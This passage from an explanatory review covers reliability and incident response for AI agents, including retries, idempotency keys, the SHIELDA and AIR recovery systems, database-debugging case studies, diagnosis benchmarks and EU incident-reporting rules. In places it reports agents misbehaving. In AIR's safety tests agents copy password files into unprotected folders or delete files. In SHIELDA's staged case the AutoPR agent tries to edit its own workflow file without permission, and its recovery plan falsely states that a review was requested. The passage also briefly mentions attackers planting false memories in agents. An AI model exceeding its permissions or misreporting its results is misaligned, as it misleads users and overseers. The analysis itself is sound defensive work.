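An outage breaks the independence assumption. Suppose all the failures come from outages that add up to 0.5% of the time, or about 3.6 hours a month, and each outage lasts much longer than a run. The calls in a run then succeed or fail together, so about 99.5% of runs succeed without retries. Adding retries doesn't raise that figure, because the second attempt meets the same outage. The team gets about five failed runs in 1,000 instead of the one it expected.

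Waiting longer between retries helps only if the total wait outlasts the outage. If the delay starts at one second and doubles each time, the agent has waited $2^k - 1$ seconds in total by its $k$th retry. To outlast a 30-minute outage, it would need 11 retries.

A circuit breaker is software that stops sending calls to a service after too many have failed. While it is "open", each call fails immediately. After a set time it lets a trial call through, and if that succeeds, normal traffic resumes. This keeps retries from adding load to an overloaded service and gives the agent a quick response, which should be an explicit error and not an empty result.

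Retries are riskier when the call changes something. If a payment call times out, the agent can't tell whether the request never arrived or the payment went through and only the reply was lost. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day, 0.5% of the calls time out, and two in five timeouts hide a successful payment. If the agent retried every call that timed out, it would make two duplicate payments a day.

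The standard protection is a unique key, which some projects in the container study use. The scaffolding sends the same key with every payment attempt, and the payment service returns the original result instead of paying again. This fails if the model generates a new key for each attempt, or if two agents create different keys for the same invoice. A key based on the invoice number avoids both problems, but it would block a legitimate second instalment unless it included the instalment number.

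A careless retry can also destroy work that had succeeded. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, describes a coding agent that wrote retry code to handle deadlocks, in which two database transactions each wait for a lock the other holds. Between attempts, the code rolled back the entire transaction, discarding earlier work that the program hadn't yet saved. The fix was to retry from a savepoint, a marker inside a transaction that lets the database undo only what came after it.

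### SHIELDA: a pattern for each exception

Choosing among these responses by hand is slow, so Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, propose software that does it while the agent runs. From 55 studies, they compiled 36 types of exception, grouped by what goes wrong (a goal, a memory, a tool and so on) and by whether it arises in planning, in execution or in both. A classifier assigns each exception to a type, and a registry supplies a handling pattern for it. There are 48 patterns, and each combines three choices:

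- what to do at once, such as retry, switch to another interface or ask the user
- how the task proceeds: carry on, skip the step or abort
- how to repair the agent's state: roll back, compensate or do nothing

When a tool call fails, SHIELDA retries it with growing delays. If the retries fail, it escalates the problem to a person, another agent or a backup module.

SHIELDA was tested on a single staged case. Zhou and colleagues asked AutoPR, an agent that edits GitHub projects, to add a nonexistent user as a reviewer and then to note in the project's README file that a review had been requested. AutoPR planned to edit its own workflow file, but GitHub blocked the edit because AutoPR lacked permission. Retrying would have failed in the same way. SHIELDA then traced the file named in the error back to AutoPR's plan and reclassified the problem as a planning fault. A new prompt forbade changes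 to workflow files, and AutoPR completed a different plan.

This example illustrates the method but gives no success rate. Zhou and colleagues simulated both the monitoring component, by reading the logs themselves, and the recovery run. They say the new plan fulfilled the user's goal, but this overstates the result. The plan put the nonexistent user's name in a text file and had the README state that a review had been requested. It would have been more helpful to report that the named user didn't exist.

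The taxonomy has no type for a missing permission, so Zhou and colleagues classified GitHub's refusal as a "protocol mismatch". They also excluded studies of hardware crashes and network failures. In the invoice case, SHIELDA would probably never start, because the faulty handler discards the exception before it reaches any classifier.

### AIR: repair, then a rule against recurrence

In the incident-response system AIR (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), developers write rules with three parts: the tool that triggers the rule, a condition in plain language, and a repair. After each call to that tool, the agent's own model inspects the environment and checks whether the condition holds, without waiting for an exception. If it does, the agent carries out the repair and ends the task. It then writes a "guardrail" rule, which blocks similar plans in future before they reach a tool.

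In one example, a coding agent preparing a report copies a system's password file into an unprotected folder. A rule then requires the agent to delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files are exposed, and a new guardrail blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent, using safety-benchmark tasks that invite risky behaviour. They wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks and counted only the runs in which an incident happened. The table shows their combined results by category.

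| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Effective guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 judged repairable | 535 |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser agent | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The high repair rates exclude 445 of the coding agent's 567 incidents (78%), which Xiao and colleagues judged irreversible, for example because the agent had deleted a file or posted it online. AIR checks for an incident after the tool call, so for most of the coding incidents it could only try to prevent the next one.

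The success rate fell when the agent had to work out its own repair instead of using a written one, from 92% to 81% for the robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. The guardrails also seemed to reduce incidents, which fell on 100 coding tasks from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. But each round repeated the same tasks, so this is better evidence that AIR prevents exact repeats than that it prevents new incidents of a similar kind.

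AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35. Even taken at face value, zero in 85 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/85} \approx 3.5\%$$

at 95% confidence, and at that rate false alarms could easily outnumber real ones in a service where faults are rare. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

None of the test incidents came from a broken service or an expired credential, so AIR's performance on such faults is unknown. If an expired token kept invoices from reaching the ledger, for example, an agent that noticed the missing invoices might write a guardrail against posting invoices, which would keep blocking posts after someone renewed the token. The test for false alarms counted safe tasks flagged as incidents, so it doesn't show how often guardrails block legitimate plans.

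### An agent that shipped the wrong fix

SHIELDA and AIR both choose a repair from a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can waste time. Pinto followed a coding agent, Claude Code, as it investigated eight database incidents over ten days in a company's system for sending marketing messages. Seven ended with a lasting fix, and the eighth with a fix that treated only the symptom. In five incidents, all of which depended on many processes running at once, the agent began with a wrong cause or a wrong fix. Each fix had to pass through a delivery pipeline that took about 12 minutes, and then the team had to check whether it worked.

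In one incident, the engine was sending messages too slowly. The agent proposed and discarded six explanations before it found a limit of five items per scheduling cycle. The team raised the limit with a one-line change to a setting. In another incident, adding memory stopped the system from crashing but exposed a lock problem that the crashes had hidden.

Pinto argues that the agent was limited more by its access than by its reasoning. It couldn't query the live database itself, and the locks it needed to see were often gone by the time it looked. The database's log contained the full deadlock report, but the agent could read only the application's log, which cut the report short. The agent lacked some form of access in all five difficult incidents.

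However, Pinto also found a reasoning error in four of the five. The limit of five items, for example, was in a file the agent could have read at any time. A count of five to four is weak evidence for "more". Pinto directed the agent during the incidents and later classified them alone, so there is no measure of agreement between raters (kappa). An open-weight DeepSeek model served about 79% of the calls, and a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors.

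Better access would probably have helped, because new evidence exposed the reasoning errors and further thought did not. Pinto recommends a read-only interface to the live database, continuous recording of locks, and a written list of each hypothesis with the evidence that ruled it out. The list takes almost no effort to keep, and it stops the next session from trying the same wrong fix.

### Diagnosis and repair on benchmarks

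Benchmarks give agents more complete evidence than Pinto's agent had. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts to find faults that researchers had injected into a system of many small services. The share of correct answers ranged from 42.6% to 90.0%, depending on the agent framework and model. Replacing a Qwen model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same framework raised that share from 79.2% to 90.0% and the cost per case from $0.21 to $4.64.

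A correct answer didn't mean that the agent understood how the fault had spread. Lu and colleagues compared the set of links $E$ in the agent's account with the true set $E^*$, using the score

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|E \cap E^*|}{|E| + |E^*|}$$

No configuration averaged more than 0.67, even on the cases where it had identified the right service. An agent gets that score if it names three links when there are three, and gets two right. An engineer who knows where a fault began may therefore still not know which other services need attention. Failed attempts also took more steps than successful ones, so the length of an investigation isn't a sign of care.

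Agents commonly made the mistake of clearing a service because they saw no errors from it, when the service had stopped reporting. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that checks for such mistakes, and it raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points on two other benchmarks.

Repair is much harder for today's agents than diagnosis. On a demonstration online shop in *SRE-Marathon* (2026), only one method handled any fault from start to finish. It handled 2 of 59 faults with GPT-5.6 Luna and 1 of 57 with another model. The methods that located faults best relied heavily on explicit rules. *SREGym* (2026) scores diagnosis and repair separately, and counts a full success only when an agent gets both right in the same run. This is sensible because an agent can clear a symptom by restarting a service without finding the cause.

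Tests based on written reports are less informative. Tran and colleagues gave language models the titles and summaries of 950 public incident reports and compared the causes and repairs the models proposed with what the engineers had written. Scores were modest, but similar wording raises a score, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can score well while naming the wrong cause.

A team can reasonably let an agent propose a cause for the fault, as long as someone works out what else would be true if the diagnosis were right and checks for that before shipping the fix. Meanwhile, a rollback or suspension can limit the damage.

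### When nobody knows whether it was an attack

When an invoice agent pays a supplier into the wrong bank account, the on-call engineer may not know at first whether the cause was a clerk's typo or a fraudster's email. A security team would isolate the agent and preserve the evidence, while a reliability team would try to resume payments.

| Step | How it helps | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the agent | Restores service quickly | Erases anything held only in the running process |
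| Roll back its memory | Removes the wrong account number | May overwrite the record of who supplied it |
| Cut off its network access | Stops further theft or leakage | Stops legitimate payments too |
| Revoke its credentials | Shuts out anyone who has stolen them | Breaks other jobs that share them |

Automated repair can also remove evidence. One of AIR's example rules has a browser agent close a suspicious email and then delete it from the inbox. This protects the user, but an investigator would want the email to find out who sent it and who else received it.

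Taking a copy first avoids much of the conflict. The engineer could block new payments, save the agent's memory, trace and settings to separate storage, and start a clean instance of the agent that prepares payments for a person to approve. The original stays isolated until someone has examined it. If an attack remains possible, the clean instance also needs new credentials and shouldn't load the old memory unchecked.

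The copy takes time, which has a cost. Let $p$ be the probability of an attack, $L$ the loss if the evidence disappears, $c$ the cost of each minute of downtime and $t$ the minutes needed to make the copy. Copying first is worthwhile if

$$pL > ct$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance of an attack, a loss of $20,000, and five minutes of downtime at $100 a minute. The expected loss is $1,000 and the downtime costs $500, so the engineer should copy first. These numbers are invented, and $p$ will often be a guess, but the example shows that the evidence can be worth saving even when an attack is unlikely. The inequality leaves out the value of the evidence if the cause was an accident, which can be considerable, as Pinto's vanished locks show.

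Continuous recording reduces $t$ because the evidence is already stored safely when the fault appears. A company can set this up without knowing whether its next incident will be an accident or an attack.

### What companies have to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, including accidental ones. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers much the same kinds of harm as the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A near miss doesn't count, and late fees on 14 invoices almost certainly wouldn't either.

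As adopted in 2024, the article requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The article also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most kinds | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
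| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, which helps with silent failures because two weeks may not be enough to find the cause. The provider must also investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An urgent rollback may not count as part of an investigation, but it could destroy the same evidence, which is another reason to take a copy first.

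According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus amendments postpone the requirements for high-risk systems in the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. It is debatable how far the reporting duty binds anyone before those dates, because Chapter III also contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

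The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to accidental failures that lose or disclose personal data. A company normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong address could trigger this duty even if the agent is not high-risk.

These laws specify little about what a report on an agent should contain. Pustozerova and colleagues propose contents for security incident reports, in a paper whose two editors drew on input from 23 experts. The experts appear to be the paper's other authors, so it is closer to a joint position paper than an interview study. They want reports to describe the whole sequence of steps that led to the incident, because a single input and output rarely explains what an agent did. They also want reports to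 include every read and write to memory, the points at which one agent delegated work to another, and the messages between agents, which goes further than Ezell and colleagues' proposal for non-security incidents.

The paper doesn't settle what the reports are for. Someone who wants to reproduce an incident needs the agent's full configuration and state, while a court may need proof that nobody has tampered with the logs. More detailed reports also increase the privacy risks of keeping logs, and attackers may target the reporting system.

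Most of these records would be just as useful after an accident. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who plants false memories gradually could go unnoticed for more than six months. An outdated note in an agent's memory could go unnoticed for just as long.
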